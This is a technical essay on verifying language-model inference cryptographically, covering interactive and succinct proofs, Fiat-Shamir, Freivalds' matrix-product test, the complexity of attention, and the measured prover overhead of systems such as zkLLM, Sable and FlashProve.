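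A cheater can succeed in Kilian's protocol by getting a lucky challenge or by finding two inputs with the same hash, which would let it change the string after committing to it. Chiesa and colleagues prove that the soundness error is at most the error of the PCP plus the error of the commitment, plus a tolerance that depends on how the security proof works. The security proof has to run a cheater repeatedly to reconstruct its string from the small pieces it reveals, and this weakens the bound. With 256-bit hashes, 2⁶⁰ entries and a cheater that takes 2⁶⁰ steps, their formula bounds the commitment's error at only about 1 in 40, ignoring constant factors. Treating the hash function as perfectly random gives 2⁻¹³⁶ instead. No known attack comes near the 1-in-40 bound, and 512-bit hashes would lower that bound to about 2⁻⁹¹.

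Micali turned this construction into a certificate that a machine M, given the input x, outputs y after exactly t steps. Anyone can check the certificate without talking to the provider, in time polynomial in the lengths of M and x, in log t, and in a security parameter k that sets how hard it is to cheat. Producing it takes the provider time polynomial in t. Micali's theorem covers every deterministic computation, however sequential, including the hard problems that Hartmanis and Stearns constructed.

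For a language model, M would contain all the weights. To avoid reading them, the verifier can instead ask for a proof that the provider knows weights W that have this Merkle root and satisfy y = F(W, x, r). The proof has to show that the provider knows such weights, not just that they exist, because many sets of weights share a 32-byte root and some of them might give the wrong answer. A proof system has this property, called "knowledge soundness", if an algorithm could extract suitable weights from any provider that convinces the verifier often enough. Chiesa and colleagues construct such an algorithm for Kilian's protocol. With such a proof, the verifier's work per request can be polylogarithmic in both N and T, apart from reading the prompt and answer. For an open model, a verifier that doesn't trust anyone else's root still has to read all the weights once to compute it.

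### Why statistical soundness can't go as far

Kilian's and Micali's systems are only computationally sound, and there is good reason to think that no single-provider system can be as general and also withstand a provider with unlimited computing power. The argument uses two classes of problems: EXP, those a machine can solve in exponential time, and PSPACE, those it can solve with polynomial memory. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, the problems that have a statistically sound interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier are exactly those in PSPACE.

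One half of the theorem is enough here, namely that every problem with such a proof is in PSPACE. To decide whether a claim is true, a machine can compute how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier. It goes through every possible conversation, averaging over the verifier's random choices and picking the reply most likely to convince the verifier at each of the prover's turns. If the best prover usually succeeds, the claim is true. There are exponentially many conversations, but each has polynomial length and the machine can reuse the same memory for all of them, so polynomial memory is enough.

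If every deterministic computation had a statistically sound proof that a verifier could check in time polynomial in the input length and log T, then every problem in EXP would be in PSPACE. This is because log T is polynomial in the input length for an exponential-time computation, so the verifier would run in polynomial time. The two classes would then be equal, since every problem in PSPACE is already known to be in EXP. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states and can't repeat one without running forever.

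Nobody has proved that EXP is larger, so this limit is conditional, but Micali notes that researchers widely believe it is. He also remarks on the apparent paradox that a prover with limited computing power can convince the verifier of more statements than an unlimited one can. This is because a verifier can trust a proof in his system only if the prover lacked the computing power to find a false one.

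The limit concerns arbitrary exponential-time computations, which don't include running a language model. But the same search through conversations also shows that if a verifier works for v steps, its statistically sound proofs can only cover problems that a machine could solve with memory polynomial in v. This is consistent with the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the verifier's work depends on circuit depth, because a machine can evaluate shallow circuits with little memory.

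Using several provers that can't communicate also avoids the limit, without any assumption about their computing power. In such a protocol, the verifier might put a series of questions to one prover and a single question from that series to another. The second prover doesn't know the rest of the series, so its answer can depend only on the question it received, as if it were reading from a string fixed in advance. Isolation thus does the work of Kilian's Merkle root. With isolated provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in EXP and more. However, at least two parties now have to do the computation, and the verifier has to be sure that they don't exchange messages during questioning, which would be hard to establish for two commercial cloud services. (Having two competing providers challenge each other's answers is a different method, and depends on one of them being honest.)

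Cryptography can partly replace isolating the provers. The verifier encrypts the questions for different provers separately and sends them all to one provider, which computes each answer under encryption. This prevents each answer from carrying information about the other questions, though the answers can still be correlated. *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) connects this condition with the "no-signaling" correlations studied in quantum physics. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum used this approach to check any polynomial-time computation with one message in each direction, in time polynomial in the logarithm of the computation's length. The soundness of their method rests on conventional assumptions about encryption, but the verifier has to keep its decryption keys secret.

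### Removing the conversation

A customer may want to receive a proof without sending challenges, and to store it or pass it on to others. The Fiat-Shamir transformation, which Micali's certificates use, replaces each random challenge with a hash of everything the provider has sent so far. The verifier recomputes the hashes, which adds little to its work.

The provider still must not be able to predict the challenge when it chooses its message. In the sumcheck example, a provider that knew the first challenge would be 3 could claim a sum of 5 and send 41 + 24X. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and its value at 3 is 12, the same as the true polynomial's. The provider could then answer the second round honestly and pass every check. When a hash generates the challenge, the provider can't choose it directly, but it can try different false messages in private until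 one produces a favourable challenge. An error of 2% would be too high, because the provider would need only about 50 attempts on average. Non-interactive systems therefore need much smaller errors than interactive ones.

Proofs that Fiat-Shamir is secure usually treat the hash function as a perfectly random function, or random oracle, but real hash functions are short public programs. Goldwasser and colleagues called it highly questionable whether any such program could play this role for all protocols, though the known failures involved contrived examples. In 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov) showed that a cheater can make a proof system that had appeared sound accept false statements. Roughly, the cheater chooses a program that evaluates the hash function, and so can anticipate the challenge.

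The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealized models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks from it because the situations are still highly contrived. Both can be right, because the attack rules out a guarantee for every program, but a cheater has far less freedom when the verifier fixes the architecture and weights in advance than when it accepts any program. A provider that chooses its own secret weights has more freedom than one whose weights the verifier has fixed.

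Gentry and Wichs (2011) found a different problem with the assumptions behind short non-interactive proofs. An assumption is falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has won. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because the referee only has to multiply the factors. Cryptographers usually prove a system secure with a reduction, an algorithm that could use any successful cheater to win such a game. Gentry and Wichs studied short non-interactive proofs for all of NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have a witness that is easy to check. They showed that no reduction that uses the cheater only as a black box can base the security of these proofs on a falsifiable assumption, if the cheater may choose the statement after seeing the public parameters.

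An efficient program could imitate the cheater by presenting true statements with honest proofs. For hard problems, no efficient observer can tell true statements from false ones, so the reduction couldn't distinguish the program from the cheater. The reduction would then win the game without a real cheater, which means the assumption was already false.

Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibilities in succinct arguments*, summarize the consequence of this result as a need for non-falsifiable assumptions. The result doesn't show that short proofs are impossible or insecure. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe certificates of correct computation as practically unforgeable "under standard cryptographic assumptions". That description is too generous for short non-interactive proofs about secret weights, which are a witness in the sense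 of NP, unless "standard" includes non-falsifiable assumptions or the random oracle. Kilian's protocol avoids the barrier through interaction and needs only a collision-resistant hash function. The scheme of Kalai, Raz and Rothblum avoids it by covering only deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier has.

### What remains of "only re-execution works"

With help from a provider that can't break the hash function used, a verifier can be confident of the output of any deterministic computation without doing about T work. Once the verifier has read the statement, work polylogarithmic in T is enough. For low-depth computations, interactive proofs achieve something similar without any cryptographic assumption.

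Re-execution may still be the only universal method for a verifier who receives only the output. If a provider refuses to produce a proof, a customer who wants to check the output must re-run the model or use statistical tests of the text.

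## What each transformer operation costs to compute and to check

Kilian's and Micali's proof systems treat a language model like any other program. But most of a transformer's work is matrix multiplication, and a verifier who has the intermediate results can check it with a short random test, without any proof from the provider. Some of the other operations have no such shortcut. The examples below use a text of 4,096 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B, which represents each token as a list of 5,120 activations.

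### Products with a weight matrix

A typical step multiplies a table X of activations, with 4,096 rows and 5,120 columns, by a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix W. This takes

2 × 4,096 × 5,120² ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations.

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a way to check a claimed result Y without computing the product. The verifier picks a vector s of 5,120 random numbers and tests whether

Ys = X(Ws).

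The verifier saves work by first multiplying W by s, which gives another vector, and then multiplying X by that vector, so it never multiplies two matrices together. Computing Ws takes 2 × 5,120² ≈ 5.2 × 10⁷ operations, and the products with X and Y take 2 × 4,096 × 5,120 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁷ each. The total is about 1.4 × 10⁸ operations, around 1,600 times fewer than computing the matrix product XW requires.

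For example, suppose the correct result for a single row is (4, 6) and s = (5, 2). The correct row gives 5·4 + 2·6 = 32. A false row (4, 7) gives 34, so the verifier rejects it. The false row (6, 1) also gives 32 and would pass, but a provider that doesn't know s can find such a row only by luck. For any given error, once every entry of s is fixed except one that multiplies a wrong value, at most one value of that entry makes the error cancel out. If the verifier picks each entry at random from a set S of size |S|, a wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/|S|. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) computes modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which makes this probability about one in 17 million. Using k independent vectors reduces it to 1/|S|ᵏ.

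### One token at a time

During decode, X has only one row, so the product takes 2 × 5,120² ≈ 5.2 × 10⁷ operations. Computing Ws takes the same number, so the check requires slightly more computation than the product itself. A verifier who waits for the complete answer can use the same Ws for every token and keep most of the saving, but one who checks each token as it arrives, with a new s each time, saves no computation.

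Tramèr and Boneh avoid this by using the fact that the weights stay the same. The verifier picks s once, computes Ws in advance and stores both vectors. When the provider claims that the activations x give the result y, the verifier tests whether

y · s = x · (Ws).

Each side takes about 2 × 5,120 operations, so the whole check takes about 20,480, which is 2,560 times fewer than the product takes.

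Preparing these vectors for a whole model takes about two operations per weight, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations for a model with 32 billion weights. Running the model on one token takes roughly as many. The verifier still has to read every weight at least once, or trust someone who has, but precomputation lets it do so during setup instead of on every request.

The first of the method's three drawbacks is the amount of data the verifier needs. It must have the result of every matrix product, and Qwen2.5-32B produces about 4.8 million such numbers per token. At four bytes each, the numbers for 4,096 tokens take up 79 GB, more than the 64 GB of the weights in 16-bit format. In Slalom, the verifier is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, in the same machine as the untrusted graphics processor that does the multiplying. Even a small image-recognition network, VGG16, requires over 50 MB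 of traffic between the two per image, which Tramèr and Boneh consider prohibitive over a network. Sumcheck needs far less communication. In the version that Ghodsi and colleagues use, checking a product with n outputs per input takes 4 log₂ n numbers, but the verifier's time is still proportional to the size of the weight matrix.

The second drawback is that s must stay secret. A provider that knew s could construct false results like (6, 1) that pass the test, and it learns a little about s from each acceptance or rejection. Tramèr and Boneh show that using s for n tests raises the soundness error by at most a factor of n. Qwen2.5-32B has seven weight matrices in each of its 64 layers, so 4,096 tokens require about 1.8 million tests. With one secret vector per matrix, the bound would be 11%, but with two it is below one in 10⁸. It is also hard to convince a third party of the result, because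 they would have to trust that the customer chose s at random and never revealed it.

Finally, the test needs exact arithmetic instead of floating-point numbers. Tramèr and Boneh multiplied all weights and inputs by 2⁸ and rounded them to integers, which lowered the accuracy of their image networks by less than 0.5%. The verifier therefore checks the rounded model.

### Doing without the secret

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast check for single tokens but replaces the secret vector with public data. Its test vector is sparse, with only t nonzero entries, so the verifier has to combine only t rows of a matrix. A sparse vector alone would usually miss an error in a single number, so *Maverick* applies an error-correcting code to the results. The code turns each list of numbers into a longer one in which any error affects at least a fixed fraction δ of the positions.

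The verifier also needs the weight matrix in coded form, but this doesn't depend on the prompt, so anyone can compute it once and publish it, and anyone else can check it. The verifier chooses its t positions after the provider has answered. A wrong result passes one test with probability at most

(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1),

where |F| is the number of values that the arithmetic allows. Suppose that δ is 0.2, the numbers have 31 bits and the verifier wants an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The formulas in *Maverick* then call for two tests with 128 positions each, or about 2.6 million operations for a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. That is 20 times less than the product, but well over 100 times more than Slalom's 20,480.

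For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, Merbaum and colleagues measured 7.27 milliseconds of work for the client, including hiding the input from the server, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for the multiplication. They also report that a laptop and a desktop computer generated text from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster with verified outsourcing than on their own. This comparison favors outsourcing because the model didn't fit into either machine's memory, and the laptop on its own needed close to an hour for 128 tokens. A more informative result is that the same machines reached 7 to 33 tokens per second with Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that neither could run alone. The client has to store the coded matrices, which are larger than the weights, and Merbaum and colleagues call this storage a key bottleneck.

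*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a scheme that needs much less storage. The model's owner publishes extra information with the weights, and the client uses it to verify results from two servers that must not collude. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB, compared with 140 GB for the model. According to Merbaum and colleagues, the scheme is only computationally sound, its check uses elements of a cryptographic group instead of plain numbers, and the party that runs the setup must not collude with the computing server. That party presumably knows something that would help a server cheat, as knowing s would in Slalom.

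### Non-linear steps

Between the matrix products, a transformer rescales lists of activations, adds them up and applies a fixed curve called an activation function to each number. These steps need a few operations per activation, whereas a matrix product uses each activation thousands of times. In Qwen2.5-32B, the steps outside attention involve about 4.9 million numbers per token. At ten operations per number, a generous estimate, they take about 5 × 10⁷ operations, less than a thousandth of the 6.4 × 10¹⁰ that the matrix products take. The share is larger in small networks, and Tramèr and Boneh put it at about 1.5% for VGG16.

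A verifier who has the results of the matrix products can recompute the non-linear steps itself. This gives it the inputs to the next product, so the provider only has to send outputs. If every test passes, the verifier has checked the computation up to the next-token scores and can apply the sampling rule itself. The recomputation takes little compute only because the verifier has the activations. A provider that sends a short proof instead of the activations must also prove the non-linear steps.

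### Attention

Attention also consists largely of matrix products, but both matrices in each product change with every prompt. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers computed from its activations. The first product compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, giving a table of scores. A non-linear operation called softmax turns each row of scores into proportions. The second product uses these proportions as weights to average the values.

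Merbaum and colleagues' client recomputes attention itself. Combining this approach with Freivalds' test for the weight matrices gives the following approximate totals for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Operation | Computing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Non-linear steps outside attention | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Attention | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

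Attention makes up about 4% of the computing but nearly all of the checking, which limits the verifier's saving to a factor of about 24. At 16,384 tokens, that factor falls to about 7.

The verifier could use Freivalds' test on the two products inside attention. Qwen2.5-32B splits attention into 40 parallel "heads" per layer, each working with lists of 128 numbers. Computing a score takes about 256 operations, while testing it takes only about two. However, the verifier would have to receive the scores, and the full tables for all heads and layers have 4.3 × 10¹⁰ entries in total, more than the model has weights. About half of these entries are unused because tokens don't attend to later ones. The verifier would also have to recompute softmax for each score. The test would considerably reduce the verifier's work at this length, but the work would still grow with the square of the length.

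Rounding also makes attention hard to check exactly. In *CommitLLM*, from LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, the provider runs the model on its usual hardware and keeps a committed trace, parts of which the verifier can ask to see. The verifier checks the weight matrices with secret Freivalds vectors and recomputes the supported non-linear steps exactly. It can't recompute attention exactly, because graphics processors don't reproduce 16-bit floating-point results bit for bit, so it accepts small differences. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with texts of over 1,000 tokens, more than 99.8% of the attention outputs were within one step of the provider's on an 8-bit scale, and the largest differences were 8 and 9 steps. A dishonest provider could alter attention outputs within the allowed tolerance without being detected, so the guarantee is weaker for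 attention than for the weight matrices. A full check of one token from a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

### Why attention is hard to compute but not to check

A verifier that recomputes attention would benefit from a faster algorithm, but there is evidence that none exists for the general case. This evidence depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), an unproven but widely used assumption about k-SAT. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k of the variables. Under SETH, as k grows, no algorithm stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

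In a simpler problem called Orthogonal Vectors, the task is to find, among n lists of zeros and ones, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes time proportional to n², and SETH implies that no algorithm can solve the problem in time n²⁻ᵋ, for any fixed ε > 0, once the lists are somewhat longer than log n. Attention also compares all pairs. The lists can be encoded as queries and keys so that a pair without a shared 1 gets the highest score, and softmax then amplifies the difference until it shows in the output. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors quickly.

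Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) used this connection to prove that computing attention over n tokens, even approximately, takes essentially quadratic time if SETH is true and the length of the lists in each head grows faster than log n. Alman and Song (2023) studied heads whose lists have a length proportional to log n, and allowed an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n. They found that the time needed depends on B, the largest number in the queries, keys and values. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can compute attention in almost linear time. If B grows in proportion to √(log n), no algorithm can do it in n²⁻ᵋ steps if SETH is true. These are worst-case results about growth, so they don't set a minimum number of steps for a particular size, such as 4,096 tokens and lists of 128 numbers.

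These lower bounds also don't limit a verifier who gets help from the provider. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives a proof system for Orthogonal Vectors itself. It lets a verifier confirm the number of orthogonal pairs among n lists of length d in time roughly proportional to n · d, about the time it takes to read them. The provider still has to do the slow computation. The layered protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues gives a similar result for attention, because attention written as a circuit has many gates but little depth. Even without help, the lower bounds don't carry over directly to checking, since attention has a long output.

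### Checking one circuit on many inputs

Williams's system also handles any other circuit of additions and multiplications that someone wants to evaluate on K inputs, and the verifier evaluates the circuit only once.

Take the circuit C(a, b) = a · b and the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4), with arithmetic modulo 101. The verifier draws a line through the two inputs, (1 + 2t, 2 + 2t), which passes through the first at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. Along this line, the circuit's output is the polynomial

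(1 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 2 + 6t + 4t².

The provider sends the coefficients 2, 6 and 4. The verifier picks a random t, say 5, and runs the circuit once, at the point (11, 12). The result is 132, or 31 modulo 101, and the provider's polynomial also gives 31. The verifier then sets t to 0 and 1 in the polynomial to get both answers, 2 and 12. A false polynomial of degree two can agree with the true one at most at two of the 101 possible values of t.

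With K inputs, a curve of degree below K replaces the line. If the circuit has s gates, n input variables and degree d, the proof has about K · d numbers. The verifier's time is roughly K · max(d, n) + s, up to logarithmic factors, instead of K · s for evaluating the circuit on every input. For Orthogonal Vectors, the circuit takes one list and counts the lists orthogonal to it. The method works well here because the circuit's degree is only the length of the lists.

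The degree of a whole transformer is far too high for this method. Multiplying by fixed weights doesn't raise the degree, but multiplying activations with each other does. If each of 64 layers only squared its activations, the degree would be 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The number of coefficients in the proof would then be much larger than the number of operations the model performs on 4,096 tokens. Real activation functions and softmax aren't polynomials, and accurate polynomial substitutes would often have a degree higher than two. A verifier could keep the degree low by applying the method to one layer at a time, but it would then need the activations between layers.

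### The role of randomness

Freivalds' test, sumcheck and Williams's system all accept a false result with some small probability. A verifier who insisted on certainty would probably have to do much more work. Carmosino and colleagues proposed a hypothesis about this in 2016, the Nondeterministic Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when k is large enough, a proof that no assignment satisfies a k-SAT formula does not in general let a deterministic verifier confirm it substantially faster than by trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

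They had also proposed a version for verifiers who make random choices, but Williams proved that version false. With help and some random bits, a verifier can confirm in about 2^(n/2) time that such a formula has no solution. He concludes that either a little randomness substantially changes the length of proofs, or the deterministic hypothesis is false too.

Künnemann (2018) notes in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* that the deterministic hypothesis extends to every problem to which k-SAT can be reduced efficiently without randomness. If attention is such a problem, no proof from the provider would let a deterministic verifier check it in much less than quadratic time in the worst case, so a verifier would need to make random choices to check it much faster.

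No known deterministic check of a matrix product is nearly as fast as Freivalds' test. According to Künnemann, the best known general deterministic method is to recompute the product and compare. He shows that a deterministic algorithm can detect errors in a product of two n × n integer matrices in time close to n² if at most n of the n² entries are wrong. Larger numbers of errors are harder to detect this way because they can cancel each other out. A provider that swaps in another model would change most entries, but checking a random selection of them would expose that.

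Verifiers need little randomness in practice. Künnemann cites refinements of Freivalds' test that use only about log₂ n random bits, or about 13 for a matrix with 5,120 rows. But so few bits allow only thousands of possible test vectors, so a single test has a larger soundness error than one using a vector of 5,120 independent random numbers.

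## How much extra work proofs demand of the provider

Short proofs reduce the verifier's work but increase the provider's. An honest provider has to state the correct output before it can prove anything about it, so it must do at least as much work as the fastest way of computing that output requires. Nobody knows a general way to get a large model's exact output with much less work than T, unless the provider has stored it from an earlier request. The provider's total work is therefore T plus the work of producing the proof. In theory that extra work can be small, but in practice it is still dozens of times T.

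### What theory requires

Proving a matrix product adds almost nothing to the provider's work. Solberg credits Justin Thaler with a 2013 prover whose work for matrix products is linear in the computation. Suppose Y = XW, where X has 4,096 rows and W is a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix. The verifier asks for the extension of Y at a random point, which is a sum of 5,120 terms, each a number derived from X times a number derived from W. To get these numbers, the provider combines the rows of X into one row and the columns of W into one column, which takes about 4.2 × 10⁷ and 5.2 × 10⁷ operations respectively. Running sumcheck on the 5,120 terms adds little. The proof takes about 10⁸ operations in total and the product itself takes 2.1 × 10¹¹, so the overhead is about 0.05%.

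Other circuits take more work to prove, but the work still grows only in proportion to their size. Solberg reports that Libra, a 2019 system, reduced the work of the layered protocol's prover to linear for general circuits. Libra also added zero knowledge, which means the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

In *Proving as Fast as Computing* (2022), Noga Ron-Zewi and Ron Rothblum measure the prover's work in logic gates. For any Boolean circuit with S gates, they construct a short, computationally sound argument whose prover is a circuit of size proportional to S. They assume that small enough circuits can compute a collision-resistant hash function. The soundness error is a constant that the designer can choose, and repeating the protocol to make it cryptographically small multiplies the provider's work. If one run had an error of 1/2, an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take 40 runs.

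In this model, then, no lower bound on the overhead can grow with the size of the computation. The theorem is little help in estimating how much work a real proof takes, though, because a constant factor can be 5 or 5,000.

### A claimed floor for non-linear steps

Guo (2026) claims in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that part of the overhead is unavoidable. Guo reports that zero-knowledge verification takes 110 to 190 times as much work as the original computation for each non-linear activation, and that this matches a proven lower bound "up to constants". Such a bound describes how the work grows but does not set the multiplier, so figures like 110 and 190 can only come from measuring particular systems.

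People usually expect non-linear steps to take a lot of work to prove because these steps depend on the individual bits of a number, while proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime p. One simple way to prove a comparison or a rounding step is to commit to each bit separately. If p is near 2³¹, this takes 31 committed values instead of one.

Proving that every proof system has at least this encoding's overhead is harder. It would require showing that n non-linear operations need on the order of n · log p committed values under any encoding. A bound of order n would be too weak. It is also easy to derive a false contradiction. If a provider must do at least C steps, a faster provider whose work grows more slowly than C · log p may still meet that bound. With p near 2³¹, for instance, a tenth of C · log₂ p is about 3C.

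Sable shows that about n committed values can be enough. Each attention score goes through an exponential function, a non-linear operation that Solberg's prover handles with one committed value, one table lookup and two terms in the equations, with p near 2³¹. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's theorem also supports this, because a non-linear operation on a 31-bit number is a small Boolean circuit and their prover's work is a constant multiple of the circuit's size. A lower bound that grows with log p could therefore hold only for a narrower class of proof systems or under a different way of counting work. The range of 110 to 190 may still be valid as a measurement, but it isn't a limit on what future systems can achieve.

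Even an overhead of 190 on every non-linear step would not explain how much work proofs take today. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the non-linear steps take about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, counting softmax at ten operations per score. Multiplying by 190 gives about 0.3 T.

### What working systems cost

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early proof system for models with billions of weights. Solberg lists 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of Llama-2-13B on an A100, an older data-centre graphics processor. Running the model on those tokens takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern serving engine completes in well under a second. This fits the statement in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), which cites zkLLM, that proofs are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. That was in February 2026, and the multiple is now much lower.

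*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the early systems for leaving out parts of the computation. It describes zkLLM as focused on specific components such as softmax, and zkGPT (2025) as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve covers every generated token of a response, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (124 million weights) and 86 for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over many machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. *NANOZK* instead makes a separate proof for each layer, so many machines can work in parallel.

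Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the figures for zkLLM with Llama-2-7B come from Anchuri and colleagues.

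| System and model | Tokens and hardware | Proving time | Provider overhead | Proof size | Verifying time | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | — | 388 s | — | 183 kB | 2.36 s | Inference with approximated non-linear steps |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048; A100 | 803 s | Thousands | — | — | As above |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | — | — | — | One token |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | — | 174 tokens/min | — | — | 1–3.7 s | All generated tokens |
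| NANOZK, GPT-2 scale | — | 43 s | — | 6.9 KB | 23 ms | Separate layers |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024; one H100 | 223 s | 72–94, against vLLM in FP8 | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s | By default, one token per request |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096; one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 50, against its own engine; about 90 against FP8 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | Whole reply; weights not hidden |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384; same | 397.5 s | 41, against its own engine | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | As above |
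| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096; same | 84.7 s | 17, against its own engine | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | As above |

Most of these figures come from the teams that built the systems. Anthropic and Solberg have published their code, so others can repeat the measurements. Attestable, a company, claims 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 2026, the company had not released anything that would let a third party rerun its benchmarks or said which proof system it used.

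Solberg compares systems that ran different models by dividing proving time by the number of weights and tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve takes 0.56 if only the active weights count. Part of the gap between zkLLM and Sable is due to hardware, since Solberg's processor has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Anthropic's report as summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). On the same model, FlashProve averages about 110 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, although a customer has to wait for a whole batch.

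The proofs also cover different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the integer model's most likely continuation of a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional policy covers every token of a reply, but accepts tokens other than the most likely one. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this policy made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling and would accept a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. Sable covers all generated tokens, the sampling and the stopping rule, but unlike FlashProve, it doesn't hide the weights, which a provider of a closed model needs to keep secret.

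FlashProve's setup, in which the provider commits to the weights, takes 39 minutes. Hiding the weights uses up random values that the provider mixed in at the start, so the provider has to repeat the setup after about 16 million requests. The setup time averages about 0.15 milliseconds per request.

### How the baseline changes the multiple

Provider overhead is proving time divided by inference time, and inference time varies more than proving time. Solberg attributes Sable's overhead of 17 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is well below 50, to a slow serving engine that takes 201 milliseconds to generate each new token of this model. The same proof takes 41 times as long as prompt processing alone.

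How much longer the proof takes than the inference also depends on the split between prompt and answer. The proof takes about the same time whatever the split, but the engine processes prompt tokens in prefill much faster than it generates new ones. Solberg's test sequences end in only 16 generated tokens, yet these take up about 30% of the 1.86 seconds of inference on Qwen2.5-32B. If a 4,096-token sequence were instead split evenly between prompt and answer, generating the answer at 37.4 milliseconds per token would take about 77 seconds, and a 92.5-second proof would take only about 1.2 times as long as the inference. But a provider that handles one request at a time leaves most of its hardware's capacity unused. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's engine generates 428.5 tokens per second, so each request uses about 5.4 seconds of processor time and the proof takes about 17 times as long.

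The arithmetic is nearly the same in all of these cases, so an overhead figure should be given with its baseline. FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to prompt processing on eight H100s in vLLM, a widely used serving program. This baseline is conservative, because the same proof would have a lower overhead relative to generating answers, which is slower.

### Where the time goes

If proving a matrix product adds only 0.05%, the large multiples must come from elsewhere, and Sable's counts help to locate their source. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the provider commits to 8.3 × 10¹⁰ values from the execution trace and makes 1.08 × 10¹¹ table lookups. The model performs about 3,100 operations for each committed value and 2,400 for each lookup, so it seems that each commitment or lookup could take many operations before the proof required as much work as the model.

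Proving is slow relative to inference because graphics processors have special circuits that make matrix operations very fast. Solberg's engine performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ of them per second during prefill. In his cost model, committing a value takes about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds on an H100 and a lookup takes 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and his own processor is about equally fast for this work. The engine could do 47,000 and 30,000 matrix operations in those times, respectively. The commitments should therefore take about 15 times as long as the inference, and the lookups should add another 12 times.

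Rounding is a major source of lookups. After each matrix product, the integer model divides the result by a power of two and rounds to the nearest integer. For example, if the result is 37 and the divisor is 8, the correct answer is 5, because 37 + 4 = 8 · 5 + 1 and the remainder, 1, lies between 0 and 7. Adding 4, half the divisor, turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest integer. The provider commits to the answer and proves that the remainder is in range. A false answer of 6 would give a remainder of −7, which is 94 modulo 101, so the range check would fail.

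But a false answer of 17 would pass that check. Since 8 · 17 = 136, which is 35 modulo 101, the remainder is 6. The proof must therefore also show that the answer is small enough that the calculation never wraps around the prime. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and intermediate sums in a transformer reach 2²⁹ or 2³⁰, so almost every step needs such a bound. Larger primes, like those in zkLLM and zkGPT, leave more room for these sums, but operations on larger numbers take longer.

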